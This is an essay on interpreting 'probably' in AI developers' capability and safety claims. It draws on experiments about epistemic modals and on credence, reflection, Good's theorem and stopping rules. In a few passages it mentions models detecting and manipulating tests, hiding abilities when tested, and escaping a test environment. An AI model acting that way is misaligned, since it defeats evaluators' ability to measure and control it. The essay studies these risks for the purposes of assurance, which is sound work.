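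Using evidence from one setting to support a claim about another requires an argument that the second is no worse, and any doubt about that argument increases the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues consider a company whose car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and ask how much further the car must drive in a second city to support the same safety claim there. If the company is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no more driving. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million.

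Language models add another reason for doubt. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its failure rate in testing may be poor evidence of its failure rate in use.

A failure rate belongs to a model together with its prompts, tools, users and settings. A defender of the rate view can accept this, much as someone who calls a car fast can accept that its speed depends on the road. But a claim that mentions no conditions doesn't specify a rate.

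### Tools that exist, and tools that do not

If the specialist tools had made no difference, the chance of all five successes falling among the 20 June attempts, and none among the 60 in March, would be about 1 in 1,550. The tools almost certainly raised the rate, so the 4.9% bound still holds for the developer's test conditions.

But the March claim also covered tools that an attacker could get, and with those tools the failure rate was probably already around 25% in March. On the rate view, a claim that this rate was very low was false when the developer made it, even though the developer had not tested the model with those tools.

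The case is less clear if nobody had invented the tools until May. If the March claim covered only the methods that existed in March, it was true when the developer published it, but the same claim made in May would have been false, even though the model had not changed and nobody had tested it yet. If the claim covered every method anyone will ever invent, hardly any claim of inability would be true, because somebody could train the model further on the dangerous task or build a tool that does nearly all of the work itself.

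The most useful reading lies between these, and covers whatever methods reach attackers while people are relying on the claim, usually until the developer's next assessment. A claim made in March and meant to last until September would cover tools invented in May. An invention that nobody in March could have foreseen could make the claim false, but the developer might still have been justified in making it. On this reading of the rate view, whether the claim is true doesn't depend on tests that haven't been run, but it does depend on which tools are built during the period.

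A developer can allow for such tools by leaving a margin, claiming safety only if the model would stay below the capability threshold even after elicitation improves. According to its changelog, Anthropic's policy took two steps in this direction in October 2024. It required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. It also called for a new comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute (roughly, a measure of the resources behind a model's training) had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. The interval had previously been three months, which Anthropic said forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones.

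The body of version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, states no such margin. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It promises a risk report every three to six months, and a separate discussion when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those in the last report. This schedule limits how long an outdated claim can stand, but someone could find a better elicitation method the day after a report. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its safeguards, saying it cannot make guarantees given "continually adaptive attackers".

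### "Probably" is still in the sentence

Suppose everyone knows that a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 30% of attempts. "The next attempt will probably fail" would then be a fair report of the rate, but "The model probably cannot do this" would be absurd, because the model certainly can. The "probably" in the March sentence therefore doesn't report a failure rate. A defender of the rate view has to divide the sentence into a claim that the model's success rate is very low, even with tools an attacker could get, and a "probably" that gives the developer's credence in that claim.

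The developer could try to avoid stating a credence by reporting only that all 60 attempts without special tools were clean, and that the 95% upper bound on the rate under those conditions is 4.9%. The June test would not make either statement false. But someone deciding whether the model is safe to release wants to know the rate with better tools, and the developer can estimate that only by judging how much the tools would help. It can only say how confident it is in that judgement, and its confidence must be consistent with what it expects the two-week test to find.

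The dispute about evidence then starts again. "The rate with specialist tools is probably very low" might have been a fair summary of the developer's evidence in March, but it is plainly a bad summary of the institute's evidence in June. The true rate determines whether the model was dangerous, but not which evidence "probably" referred to.

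## What experiments show about how people judge such claims

In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, then a senior US health official, said the drug hydroxychloroquine "might be effective" against Covid-19. By July he had concluded from randomised trials that it was not effective. In *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell use his remark to show where three accounts of "might" disagree.

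| View | True in March? | True in July? | Withdraw it in July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextualism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relativism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Objectivism | No | No | Yes |

Contextualists judge the claim by what people knew in March. Including evidence they could have obtained makes no difference if nobody could have had the trial results by then. Relativists judge the claim by what the person assessing it knows. Under objectivism, which Cantwell defends, the claim is true only if someone who knew all the facts at the end of inquiry would judge it true. Fauci is not at fault for speaking as he did under any of the three views. If objectivism is extended to "probably", it faces the problem of Price's surgeon, because someone who knew all the facts would have no use for the word.

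Expressivists expect people to reject or withdraw such a claim once they have better information, but it is less clear what expressivists should expect people to say about whether the claim was true. Yalcin, an expressivist, predicts that people will hesitate. On the failure-rate view, the part of the March claim about the model was false from the start, as it would be on an objectivist view.

### Not false, but worth taking back

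In an experiment by Knobe and Yalcin (2014, *Epistemic modals and context*), participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read about a mobster, Fat Tony, who fakes his own death and plants convincing evidence of his murder. On television, Expert A says "Fat Tony is dead" and Expert B says "Fat Tony might be dead". The 130 participants who passed an attention check each rated one statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Average agreement was about 5 with "What Expert B said is true" and about 2 with "What Expert B said is false". Participants knew that Tony was alive, so the simplest relativist rule predicts the reverse.

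In a second experiment, with 123 people, Tony watches the programme and gives the verdict himself, which is closer to the case of overhearing Sally in the coffee queue. Agreement with his verdict on Expert B averaged 4.86 when he said "true" and 3.19 when he said "false". For Expert A's flat claim, the averages were 2.03 and 6.77. People still leaned towards the contextualist answer on Expert B, but 3.19 is high if contextualism is right, because Tony's private knowledge was not part of the experts' evidence and his "false" should have looked like a plain mistake.

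Knobe and Yalcin then tested Sally's case on 159 people. They changed the story so that Sally considers all her information and concludes that there is no way to know for sure where Joe is. She says that Joe might be in Boston, and George immediately gets an email from Joe in Berkeley. Agreement that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said ("Ok, scratch that") averaged above 5, while agreement that she had said something false averaged about 3. When Sally said that Joe *was* in Boston, the two ratings did not differ significantly. Phillips and Mandelkern (2020), in *Eavesdropping*, repeated this experiment and found the same gap.

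This weakens MacFarlane's argument. He inferred that Sally's claim was false from her readiness to take it back, but most people seem willing to accept the retraction without accepting that the claim was false.

Similarly, people can think it appropriate to reject a claim that they don't judge false. Khoo (2015) asked people to imagine that they were part of the Fat Tony investigation and knew he was alive. *Might do better* (Beddor and Egan 2018) reports that agreement that the expert's "might" claim was false averaged only 2.4, while agreement that it would be appropriate to answer "No, Fat Tony is alive, he faked his own death" averaged 5. Khoo argues that a listener can say "no" to resist what a speaker wants others to accept, without calling the statement false. For example, if someone says "The bank is open" on weak evidence, a listener can answer "No, the bank might be open" without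 saying that it is closed.

Knobe and Yalcin similarly suggest that a speaker who takes back a claim undoes its effect on what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. On this account, a developer that withdraws its March claim in June is telling readers to stop relying on it, without saying whether it was true in March.

The wording of a withdrawal may matter, though. In another experiment, 82 people judged whether the experts were right to say "I was wrong" after Tony turned up alive. Agreement averaged 6.53 for Expert A and 4.04 for Expert B. So people were lukewarm about "I was wrong" as a response to a failed "might" claim, but more accepting of "scratch that" in the earlier experiment. The two experiments used different stories, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

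### Why somebody is asking

Flexible relativism lets an assessor judge a claim by someone else's evidence when that suits her purposes. The complaint against this view was that it could fit almost any verdict, and Beddor and Egan try to answer it with a rule that makes predictions. They propose that, other things being equal, people judge a "might" or "probably" claim by whichever body of evidence bears most on the question under discussion, which is whatever the people in a conversation are trying to settle. The question that matters is the one under discussion *when they judge the claim*, which may differ from the one under discussion when the speaker made it.

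Suppose a patient asks a second doctor whether what the first doctor told him is true. If he wants to know whether he is ill, she should judge the claim by her own evidence, which is better. If he wants to know whether the first doctor is competent, she should judge it by the evidence that doctor had. But on this account, whether to take a claim back always depends on what the speaker now knows. That would explain why people find it proper to withdraw a claim that they won't call false.

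They tested the rule by telling people one story with two endings. In the version closest to the 60-attempt case, John's doctor runs a test that indicates a 75% chance he does not have strep throat. She says "You probably don't have strep throat" and adds that they should do a throat culture to be safe. Two days later, the culture indicates a 90% chance that he has it. John then asks another doctor whether the first doctor's statement is true. In one ending he asks because he is deciding whether to take antibiotics, and in the other because he wonders whether he can rely on the first doctor. Participants chose which answer would be correct.

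| First speaker's claim | Chose "not true" or "false" when the issue was the facts | Chose it when the issue was competence |
|---|---|---|
| A new drug "might cure you" | 85% | 67% |
| "Fat Tony might be dead" | 59% | 33% |
| "Fat Tony is probably dead" | 69% | 53% |
| "You probably don't have strep throat" | 74% | 39% |
| The same, with reworded answers | 73% | 17% |

Each row is from a separate experiment with 104 to 229 usable responses, and the difference was statistically significant every time. Phillips and Mandelkern repeated the first version of the strep experiment and got 83% and 29%.

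Part of the gap in the strep story may come from a sentence that appears only in the competence ending, which says that the second doctor checked the first doctor's work and found no mistakes. Reading it may have made participants more likely to answer "true". The Fat Tony stories have no such sentence, and their gaps were smaller, at 26 and 16 percentage points, so purpose does seem to have an effect, though its size is uncertain.

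It is also possible that people who answer "No, it's not" are denying that John is free of strep, not that he *probably* is. To guard against this, Beddor and Egan made the second doctor in the "probably" stories only 90% sure that John has strep, which is too unsure to flatly deny that he is free of it. They also reworded the answers ("No, what she said isn't true"). Phillips and Mandelkern are not fully convinced, because someone who has to choose between yes and no may treat 90% as good enough for a no. They suggest adding a version in which the first doctor says flatly "You don't have strep" and seeing whether people call that false. If people do, the original result is weaker evidence about "probably".

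A contextualist might answer that John's purpose changes how people interpret the first doctor, so that when he wants to know about antibiotics, they take her to mean the probability given both tests. Beddor and Egan reply that she clearly didn't mean that, since everyone knows she didn't have the second result. But they concede that von Fintel and Gillies's cloud of propositions could explain the data if listeners respond to the proposition most relevant to their question, instead of the strongest one on which they have an opinion. The same change would help the theory with "probably".

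If the rule is right, an institute asked in June whether the model is dangerous will tend to call the March sentence untrue, while an auditor asked whether the March team was competent may call it true. Their answers would differ only because they were asked different questions.

### Two inspectors

Khoo and Phillips, in *New Horizons for a Theory of Epistemic Modals*, asked people whether two claims could both be true, rather than whether either one was. In their story, Inspector A examines evidence at the docks that suggests, but doesn't prove, that Fat Tony died there. Inspector B watches security footage that proves he did not. In one version, A reports that Tony "could have died at the docks", and B says in a separate conversation that he "couldn't have". In another, the Chief of Police says on television that Tony could have died there. Watching from their separate homes, A says that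 this is true and B says that it is false. The 240 participants each read one version and rated the statement that at least one of the inspectors' claims must be false.

A relativist has to agree with that statement in both versions, because "could have" and "couldn't have" contradict each other on whatever body of evidence the assessor uses. A contextualist can agree or disagree with it in the first version, because each inspector may have been talking about his own evidence. In the second version the Chief made one claim, with one truth value, so the contextualist has to agree that an inspector was wrong.

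Average agreement was 4.13 in the first version and 4.65 in the second, both near the middle of the scale. When the stories used flat claims that Tony did or didn't die at the docks, agreement averaged about 6 in both versions. The low rating in the first version is a problem for relativists, and the low rating in the second is a problem for both sides.

Khoo and Phillips checked whether people had simply misunderstood "what the Chief said". They gave other participants the sentence "I have served on the police force for twenty years". When the inspectors said this and its denial about themselves, agreement that one claim must be false averaged only 2.64. When they gave opposite verdicts on the Chief's statement about himself, it rose to 5.67. People had no trouble working out whose service was at issue. (A remaining worry is that "could have died" can also mean that Tony had a narrow escape,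 though the inspectors were reporting what they had found, which makes that reading unlikely.)

Their own theory draws on both views. The speaker's situation determines what kind of evidence a "might" claim is about. One kind is "the best available evidence", which differs between situations, so a claim about it can be true in A's situation and false in B's. In the 60-attempt case, "the model probably cannot do this" could be about the developer's own tests, and then the June result does not affect whether it is true. If it is instead about the best available evidence, it may have been true in March and is false in June. People who judge the claim differently may be interpreting it in different ways.

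### The same answers for "I think"

If a doctor says "I don't think you have strep throat", a later throat culture may show that she was wrong about the infection, but it can't show that she misreported what she thought. Phillips and Mandelkern used this distinction to check what the earlier experiments measured. They repeated one experiment from each of the three main studies and added versions with "I think" or "I don't think".

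The results were similar. People thought Sally should take back "I think Joe is in Boston" but were less willing to call it false. In the strep story, 75% said the first doctor's "I don't think you have strep" was not true when John was deciding about antibiotics, but 27% said so when he was asking about her competence. In the inspectors' story, average agreement that one claim must be false was 5.69 for flat claims, 5.16 for "I think" and 4.62 for "could have".

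Hardly anyone would conclude that the truth of "I think Joe is in Boston" depends on what a listener later finds out about Joe. Phillips and Mandelkern therefore argue that the same pattern of answers can't support relativism or expressivism about "might" or "probably". They don't claim to have refuted either view. They also say the judgements don't directly support contextualism, though they add that it benefits if it was already the default view.

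They offer two explanations that would cover both kinds of sentence. The first is that people asked about truth often judge the speaker's proposal about which possibilities to take seriously. The first doctor's proposal was misleading if John wants the facts about his throat, but reasonable on her evidence if he wants to know whether she is reliable. The second is that "I think" and "probably" both put the unhedged claim forward cautiously, and listeners can respond either to that claim or to the whole hedged sentence. This is close to Toulmin's idea of guarded assertion.

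Phillips and Mandelkern can't rule out the relativist's reply that the two patterns look alike but have separate causes, though the match across three quite different tasks makes it hard to believe. They also suggest testing the first explanation by having somebody report that John's *mother* thinks he doesn't have strep. Someone who says this isn't usually proposing anything about John's throat, so people should not call the report untrue when the culture comes back, unless they treat his mother as an authority.

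### One meaning or several

An average of 4 on a seven-point scale can mean that everyone was unsure, or that half agreed and half disagreed. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell reanalysed the data from Knobe and Yalcin and from Khoo and Phillips and found a good deal of such disagreement. Answers about "might" and "could" were much more spread out than answers about unqualified claims, with participants on both sides of the midpoint.

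They then ran an experiment to sort people by how they understood "might". The 540 participants in the final sample read 12 short scenarios. In one, Jed, who has poor eyesight, sees a man approaching a coffee shop at 14:10 and says "That person might be Fred". At 14:12 a security worker with a close-up camera sees that the man can't be Fred, who has a scar. Participants answered yes or no to four questions. The shares of "yes" across all the scenarios were as follows.

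| Question | "Might be Fred" | "For all we know, is Fred" | "Is Fred" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the speaker justified? | 91% | 89% | 75% |
| Was it true at 14:10, before the new fact? | 71% | 71% | 39% |
| Is it true now, at 14:12? | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Can it and the new fact both be true? | 34% | 41% | 17% |

Next, participants saw the answers of three fictional people, who had responded as a relativist, a contextualist and an objectivist would. They read criticisms of each and chose whose work deserved approval for payment. A statistical analysis of these choices classified 58% of participants as relativists, 24% as contextualists and 18% as objectivists. The groups' earlier answers also differed as expected. The relativist group usually said that the "might" claim was true at 14:10 and no longer true at 14:12.

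This is the best experimental evidence for relativism so far, but it seems to conflict with Knobe and Yalcin's results. The method probably explains some of the difference. These participants had to judge each claim at two times, with the change of information spelled out, which made it easy to change their verdict. They also had to pick one of three ready-made positions, so it is not surprising that they fell into three groups.

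The comparison sentences raise a bigger doubt. "That person is Fred" was false at 14:10 on every theory, yet 39% of answers called it true then. Some participants must have taken "true at 14:10" to mean something like "reasonable at 14:10", even though the group as a whole distinguished truth from justification. On the usual account, the camera should not affect the truth of "for all we know, that person is Fred", because the sentence is explicitly about the speakers' evidence. Yet people changed their verdict on it, as they did with "I think". Only 27% of answers said that it was still true at 14:12, and all three groups treated it much as they treated "might".

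So the three groups may share one meaning of "might" but interpret the question "is it true now?" differently. Whether or not they do, a developer can't assume that everyone who reads "probably" in its report will later judge the claim by the same standard.

The relativist majority also didn't behave as MacFarlane's theory requires. A week later, 461 of the participants returned to judge 18 scenarios in which speakers failed to take back claims that had turned out badly. Relativists and objectivists should have objected when the claim used "might". Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell report that participants on average showed no strong preference about the duty to retract, in this experiment or a second one. Only objectivists with training in logic applied the duty to "might" claims. Marques also takes her experiments on retraction to count against relativism. People readily agree that Sally *may*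 take her claim back, but it is much less clear that they think anyone *must*, and MacFarlane's norm would be supported only if they did.

### How much carries over to "probably"

Most of these experiments used "might" or "could". The direct evidence on "probably" comes from three experiments by Beddor and Egan and one replication, which together used only two stories. They support one conclusion fairly well, which is that people judge a "probably" claim differently depending on what they want to know.

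None of the four asked about taking back a "probably" claim. The "I think" results help a little, because someone who says "I think Joe is in Boston" leans towards believing he is there, much as someone who says "Joe is probably in Boston" does. People found it appropriate to withdraw the "I think" claim. They would very likely say the same of "probably", and perhaps more firmly than of "might", because the speaker has made a stronger claim. It is harder to predict from the "might" experiments whether they would call the original "probably" claim false. In the one comparison available, participants were somewhat more willing to call Sally's "I think" claim false than her "might" claim.

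These stories also differ from the March report in how people handled the evidence. John's doctor interpreted her test correctly and told him that a better one was coming, and Fat Tony's forensic expert reviewed the evidence with care. The developer skipped a two-week test and didn't mention it. Readers might call its claim unjustified but true, or they might be less inclined to judge the claim by the available evidence, because the developer chose not to gather more. A version of the strep story in which the doctor could have ordered the culture on the first day but didn't, and never mentioned it, would help show which.

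## How a present probability should take account of tests not yet run

When John's doctor told him he probably didn't have strep throat, she also recommended a throat culture, and she must have had some idea of how it might turn out. Her confidence in the diagnosis had to be consistent with her expectations about the culture. The arithmetic connecting them is about credences, so it holds whichever view of the word "probably" is right.

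### The average of what one might come to think

Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.9 that its model lacks a dangerous capability, and is considering a test for it. The test will raise an alarm with probability 0.8 if the model has the capability and with probability 0.05 if it doesn't.

An alarm occurs if the model has the capability and the test detects it (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), or if the model lacks it and the alarm is false (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). The probability of an alarm is therefore 0.125. False alarms account for 0.045 of that 0.125, so an alarm should lower the developer's credence from 0.9 to 0.045 ÷ 0.125 = 0.36. A clean result should raise it to 0.855 ÷ 0.875, or about 0.977.

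If we weight each of these credences by the chance of the result that would produce it, the average is 0.125 × 0.36 + 0.875 × 0.977 ≈ 0.9, which is where the developer started. This is no coincidence. Let L be the claim that the model lacks the capability, and let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results, exactly one of which will occur. Then

P(L) = P(E₁) × P(L given E₁) + P(E₂) × P(L given E₂) + …

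Someone who learns E₁ and nothing else should change her credence in L to P(L given E₁), a step called conditionalization. The right-hand side is then the average of the credences she might have after the test. So a present credence must equal the average of the credences one might have later, weighted by the chance of each result. We can call this the expected-credence rule.

An unrun test is therefore no reason, by itself, to change a credence. A developer that lowers its 0.9 slightly because the test might raise an alarm is counting that possibility twice. The developer also can't claim in advance any of the increase to 0.977 that a clean result would bring. This mistake may be more tempting because the test will most likely come back clean, but the small chance of a large fall exactly offsets the likely increase.

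Thinking about an unrun test can still reveal that a developer's opinions are inconsistent. Suppose the developer's credence that the model lacks the capability is 0.9, but its chief tester puts the chance of an alarm on this test at 30%. With these detection and false-alarm rates, a 30% chance of an alarm implies a credence of only about 0.67, so one of the numbers has to change. The same rule limits the developer's confidence in the March case to 70%, since success in the two-week test would have lowered its credence to zero.

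### Reflection and its exceptions

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a closely related rule, called reflection. In its simplest form, the rule is that a rational person who is certain she will later have a credence of 0.7 in some claim should have that credence now. Pruss (2015), in *Van Fraassen's reflection principle*, points out that this is a special case of the averaging rule. He adds that the successive credences of someone who keeps conditionalizing form a martingale, a sequence that can rise or fall but whose expected change is always zero, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

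One argument for obeying the principle is about bets and trades. Van Fraassen's *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995) describes a boy called Pierino who is willing to give three marbles for one block today, and knows that in a year he will be willing to give three blocks for one marble. If he sells three marbles now and buys them back next year, he gets one block and gives up nine, so he ends up eight blocks poorer. Someone who can foresee which way her credences will drift can lose money on bets in the same way.

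By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on bets, and appealed instead to a weather forecaster's professional standards. In his example, a forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, but anyone who reads his manual can work out that he will announce less than 20% in the morning, whatever data arrive overnight. His evening figure is then plainly not his best estimate. Van Fraassen concludes that a present opinion must lie within the range of opinions one might come to have. This requirement is weaker than the averaging rule. A credence of 0.95 lies between 0.36 and 0.977, but it breaks the averaging rule if the chance of an alarm is 0.125. Unlike the averaging rule, the requirement covers people whose opinions are too vague for exact numbers.

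*Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) instead gives an argument from accuracy, on which a credence is irrational if some other credence is closer to every credence one might end up with. For example, a developer whose credence is 0.99, but that expects to end up at either 0.36 or 0.977, would be closer to both if it moved to 0.977 now. With a suitable measure of distance between whole sets of credences, the same reasoning yields the averaging rule.

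Reflection fails when people have reason to distrust their future opinions. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects six kinds of counterexample. In one, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You will then be 10% confident that you ate spaghetti tonight, but you shouldn't be only 10% confident now. Similarly, a developer that plans to delete its logs shouldn't base today's probability on what it will know after deleting them.

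Briggs proves that the principle holds for someone who is certain that she will conditionalize and that what she learns will be true. The proof also assumes that she knows her own credences and that she will get exactly one of her possible bodies of evidence. Anyone less certain can apply a correction. If she expects a future credence of *r* to be too high by some amount, then on the supposition that she will have that credence, her present credence should be only *r* minus that amount. Suppose the chief tester thinks that the model might recognise the test and hide its ability, so that a clean result would justify a credence of only 0.94. She also expects to forget this in the excitement of a launch and move to 0.977. The correction is 0.037, so if she learns today that her future credence will be 0.977, her credence today should be only 0.94.

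The hardest of the six cases is the one most like a model report. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a major discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs adapts the case from Luc Bovens, who used it to argue against reflection because expecting evidence against a hypothesis seems different from having it. Briggs replies that if the scientist really expects to get sound evidence against her discovery and to respond to it sensibly, she should lower her confidence now.

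That seems right, because the record of other scientists is evidence she already has. Suppose outside testers had overturned three of a developer's last ten claims that a model "probably cannot" do something. The developer would then need a good reason to be more than about 70% confident in the next such claim. The record of past tests lowers its confidence by the same amount whether or not anyone ever tests the new model.

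### How far one more result would move the credence

Two developers can have the same credence but differ in the weight of their evidence. Suppose each estimates the chance that a model's next attempt will be clean from the proportion of clean attempts so far. One has seen 9 clean attempts out of 10 and the other 900 out of 1,000, so both estimate 0.9. If the next attempt is harmful, the first developer's estimate falls to 9/11, or 0.82, and the second's to 900/1,001, or 0.899. If it is clean, their estimates rise to 0.909 and 0.9001. Both developers obey the expected-credence rule, because each one's two possible new estimates average 0.9 when weighted by the chances of a clean or harmful attempt.

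In his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes asked whether, when two probabilities are equal, we should prefer to act on the one that rests on more knowledge. He found the question "highly perplexing" but thought that the completeness of the information seemed relevant (quoted in Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

The philosopher Brian Skyrms later described a related property, resilience. A probability is resilient to a specified set of further facts if learning any one of them would change it little. It can be resilient to one kind of evidence and not to another. A thousand attempts without specialist tools would make the developer's estimate very resilient to the result of one more such attempt, but a single attempt with the tools might still change it a lot. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to the weight of evidence behind a safety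 claim unless the attempts are of the kind that matters to the claim.

The phrase "weight of evidence" also has another meaning. The statistician I. J. Good used it for how well evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation, measured by the logarithm of the evidence's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal for arguing that critical systems are safe, recommends this meaning. It also describes a popular alternative measure, the difference between the two probabilities divided by their sum. On that measure, a clean result in the developer's test scores +0.65 and an alarm scores −0.88, so an alarm is the stronger evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that evidence can look impressive and still score zero. In their example, engineers use the previous version of a system to validate a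 tool that checks test results, but this may provide no evidence about requirements that have since changed. A developer that relies on tests of last year's model could face the same objection.

### What the test is worth

In 1957, A. J. Ayer turned Keynes's question into an objection to the view that a probability is a relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view, a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding, and another given everything known about the race. Each is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer the one based on more. A contextualist who counts only evidence in hand faces a similar question about the March claim. If the claim was true relative to the 60 attempts, it is not obvious what the developer would have gained from two more weeks of work.

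Good answered Ayer in 1967 with a theorem about decisions. Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one is worth −5, and holding the model back is worth 0. If the developer's credence that the model is safe is 0.9, releasing at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the developer tests first, an alarm lowers its credence to 0.36. Releasing would then have an expected value of −2.84, so the developer holds the model back and gets 0. After a clean result, which has probability 0.875, releasing has an expected value of about 0.863. Testing first is therefore worth 0.875 × 0.863, or 0.755. The developer should be willing to give up as much as 0.355 to run the test, more than a third of the value of releasing a safe model.

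The general proof relies on the fact that a test lets the developer choose the best action for each result, instead of one action for all of them. The developer can still choose the same action every time, so free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it unless one action would be best whatever the result.

According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931. Good also extended his answer to evidence people already have but haven't looked at. Consulting a record is an observation, and it is worth making when it takes almost no effort. If nobody at the company had read the transcripts of the 60 attempts, this would be a good reason to read them before publishing.

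The value of a test depends on the decision-maker's credence before the test. At these stakes, the developer should release only if its credence in safety is above 5/6, or about 0.83. If the developer had started at 0.99, an alarm would have lowered its credence only to 0.86. It would have released the model anyway, so the test would have been worth nothing to it. A regulator who started at 0.9 would still have good reason to want the test.

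*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* argues that the conclusion is false when stated without its assumptions. The proof assumes that the test costs nothing, that the decision-maker will conditionalize on the result, and that running the test doesn't affect how the available actions turn out. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks could violate the last assumption if the model escaped the test environment.

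The theorem also assumes exact credences. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't hold for people whose credences are imprecise (between 0.6 and 0.95, say), given the existing theories of how such people should decide. Judgements about new models often involve imprecise credences, so this limitation matters, but it hardly gives a developer a reason to avoid running tests.

A careful developer might also want more than a good average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, one of which is correct. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who correctly predicts harm. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is a safe upper bound, and the paper refines this bound by accounting for each theory's plausibility.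 A developer could use such a bound to decide whether to release a model before a test has been run, without understating its own credence.

### When skipping the test is itself evidence

An outsider can learn something from a developer's decision not to run a test. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.9 that the model lacks the capability. She thinks a developer whose model has the capability will skip the test half the time, because it will often have seen warning signs, and that a developer whose model lacks it will skip the test a fifth of the time, for reasons such as cost. The probability of skipping is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. When she learns that the developer skipped the test, her credence should fall to 0.18 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.78.

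This doesn't conflict with the expected-credence rule. If she learned instead that the developer had decided to run the test, her credence should rise to about 0.935 before she saw any result, so her expected credence is still 0.9. Her credence changes because she learns something about the developer's behaviour. If she thought the developer equally likely to skip the test either way, the news wouldn't change her credence. The developer learns nothing from its own choice, since it already knows about any warning signs.

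Good's theorem helps her judge how suspicious to be. A developer that wants to make the right decision ought to run an informative test if it costs much less than it is worth. If the developer doesn't run it, it may think that no result would change its mind, or the test may cost more than she supposed. It might also want to avoid a bad result that it would have to publish, and that explanation should worry her most. The two-week test in March would have been cheap for a large company, and the report gave no reason for leaving it out.

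### Testing until the model passes

Some developers may run a test more than once. An unsafe model passes the test described above with probability 0.2. If the developer allows three independent tries and stops at the first pass, an unsafe model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. A reader's conclusion from a reported pass should therefore depend on how much she knows about the repeated tries. Starting from a credence of 0.9, she should reach the following figures.

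| What the reader learns | Credence that the model lacks the capability |
|---|---|
| The model passed the only test | 0.977 |
| The model passed at least one of up to three tests | 0.949 |
| The test raised an alarm twice, then the model passed | 0.14 |

Everyone agrees that a developer shouldn't hide the two alarms. Statisticians disagree about the case where the model passes the first test and the developer stops, but would have tried up to twice more if the model had failed. The rule for when to stop collecting data is called a stopping rule, and the question is whether it affects what the collected data show.

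In error-rate statistics, the strength of a result depends on how often the whole procedure would mislead. A procedure that allows one try passes 20% of unsafe models, while one that allows three tries passes 49%. A pass under the three-try procedure is therefore weaker evidence, even if the developer never used the extra tries. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, a leading defender of this approach, holds that data support a claim only if the procedure would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false.

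The likelihood principle implies the opposite. It holds that the evidence data provide about a hypothesis depends only on how probable each rival hypothesis makes the data that actually occurred. A first-time pass has probability 0.95 if the model lacks the capability and 0.2 if it has it, whatever the developer would have done after an alarm, so the credence should be 0.977 either way. Harold Jeffreys complained that error-rate methods can lead someone to reject a hypothesis because of results that never occurred.

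In a standard example, adapted here to model testing, a tester sees three successes in 12 attempts and wants to rule out a success rate of 50% or more. If she had planned 12 attempts, the chance of three or fewer successes at a 50% rate is 7.3%. If she had planned to stop at the third success, the chance of needing at least 12 attempts is 3.3%. By the usual 5% standard, she can rule out the rate under the second plan but not the first, even though the results are identical. Under the likelihood principle, both cases provide the same evidence about the rate.

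A developer that keeps testing until it gets a pass will eventually get one, even if the model is unsafe. Reaching a high credence in safety this way is much harder if every result counts, even when the credence takes no account of the stopping rule. Suppose the developer tests until its credence rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The odds have to rise from 9 to 1 to 99 to 1, so the complete record has to be at least 11 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. The probabilities of all such records can't add up to more than 1 if the model is safe, so they can't add up to more than 1/11 if it is unsafe. Under any stopping rule, then, the chance that testing an unsafe model will raise the developer's credence to 0.99 is at most about 9%, and with this particular test it is about 4%.

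That is a strong reply for a reader who has the complete record and trusts the detection rates. Most readers of a model report don't have that record, so they need to know the testing plan, because it affects which results they would have heard about. Developers can help by registering the plan in advance. A regulator choosing a rule for the whole industry also has reason to consider error rates, since allowing three tries would let through 49 of every 100 unsafe models instead of 20. Supporters of the likelihood principle can accept both points but still deny that an unused option to retest weakens a fully reported pass.

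### When to stop looking

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby work on assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe or secure. They require such a case to be indefeasible, a standard borrowed from the theory of knowledge. Rushby's *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* defines this to mean that no new information would change the evaluation or, more realistically, that we can imagine none that would. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) say developers and evaluators can stop when they are confident that "no credible doubts remain that could change the decision". *Assuring Transformative Technologies* words the standard in terms of credible new information.

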